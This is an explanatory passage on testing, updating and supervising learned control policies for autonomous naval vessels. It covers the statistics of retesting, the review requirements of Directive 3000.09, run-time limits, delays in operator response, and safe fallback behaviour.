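SAMUEL's designers expected learning to continue at sea. In their design, one rule set steers the vehicle while the learner tries alternatives on a simulator in the background. Periodically, a better rule set replaces the one in use. This lets the vehicle adapt without experimenting in the water, but each new rule set may never have steered a real vehicle.

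The learner also needs enough episodes to tell a better rule set from a lucky one, because a needless replacement introduces untested behavior. An 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 96 to 94 percent requires about 1,900 episodes with each rule set. At the speed of the port simulator ASVSim, all 3,800 episodes would take about 32 hours. Engineers can learn more by running both rule sets in the same minefields and examining every field that the vessel crossed under the old rules but not under the new ones.

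The risk from frequent updates adds up even if each one is fairly safe. Suppose the vehicle receives new rules every week, and each update has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault within a year is 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65 percent.

What engineers have to retest depends on the change:

- **One readable rule:** the situations it applies to, the stored failures, and a fresh set of random episodes.
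- **A retrained network:** every simulated test, followed by a few runs on the range.
- **The simulator's coefficients:** its agreement with recordings that engineers did not use for the fit, and then any policy trained with the new values.
- **A computer, sensor or communication link:** the hardware-in-the-loop tests and a supervised run at sea.
- **The waters, mission or likely opponent:** the scenario probabilities, the search for failures, and supervised trials in similar conditions.

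Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, or the countermeasures it is likely to face, have changed substantially since the weapon was approved. Background learning could unintentionally bypass this review, because each weekly change might be too small to require one even if the rules after 50 changes have little in common with the approved ones. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the one they approved, as well as with last week's. The directive also requires that operators can get unwanted behaviour corrected quickly, so engineers need a set of tests they can run in hours and an older version they can restore.

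Learning from encounters also gives opponents a way to influence the vessel. A patrol boat could stay away from the west side of the island for a month, until the vessel's updated simulator treats that side as safe, and then wait there. If ten vessels learn separately, their owner may soon have ten different policies and would learn little about the other nine by testing one. It seems safer to collect the data from all of them, train ashore, and send the whole fleet one tested update.

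### Limits and human operators

Even good tests miss some faults, so vessels also need protection while running. A *run-time limit* is a restriction that a separate program enforces whatever the policy chooses. It might keep the vessel inside a permitted area, cap its speed near other boats, or turn it back when its fuel falls below a reserve. The program can be short enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and it can stay the same while the policy changes. Like the mask in *Sim2Sea*, it cannot protect a boat that the sensors have missed.

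A human operator can notice things that the onboard limits don't cover, such as a rowing club about to launch its boats, but human decisions and radio links add delay. If an operator needs six seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do, and the command takes two more to arrive, a vessel at 25 knots travels about 103 metres before it begins to respond. With an onboard limit that triggers within a second, it travels at most about 13. Operators are therefore better at deciding whether a vessel should enter a busy area than at preventing a collision there at the last moment.

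Supervision can also make trial results look better than they are. If a vessel completes 20 runs without a collision, its failure rate is probably below 14 percent. If the operator had to take over to prevent a collision in three of those runs, the failure rate without an operator could be as high as 34 percent. Reports of sea trials should therefore give the number of interventions and the reason for each.

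This matters for the Navy's new vessels because the requirements Barrett describes include continuing to operate autonomously with all radio transmissions switched off. An operator might still be able to send a command, but would receive no pictures or reports by radio. Trials in which an operator watches live video do not show how a vessel will perform in that mode. Testers could have it sail in radio silence while people on a nearby boat watch it and keep a separate means of stopping it.

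Stopping is not always safe either. The boat that stalled off California became an obstacle for the next one. If a vehicle switches off its engine in a minefield, a current of half a metre per second carries it 300 metres in ten minutes, and it cannot steer around mines. Engineers have to choose a fallback that suits the waters, such as holding position, surfacing or returning along a route already proved clear, and test it as thoroughly as the mission.
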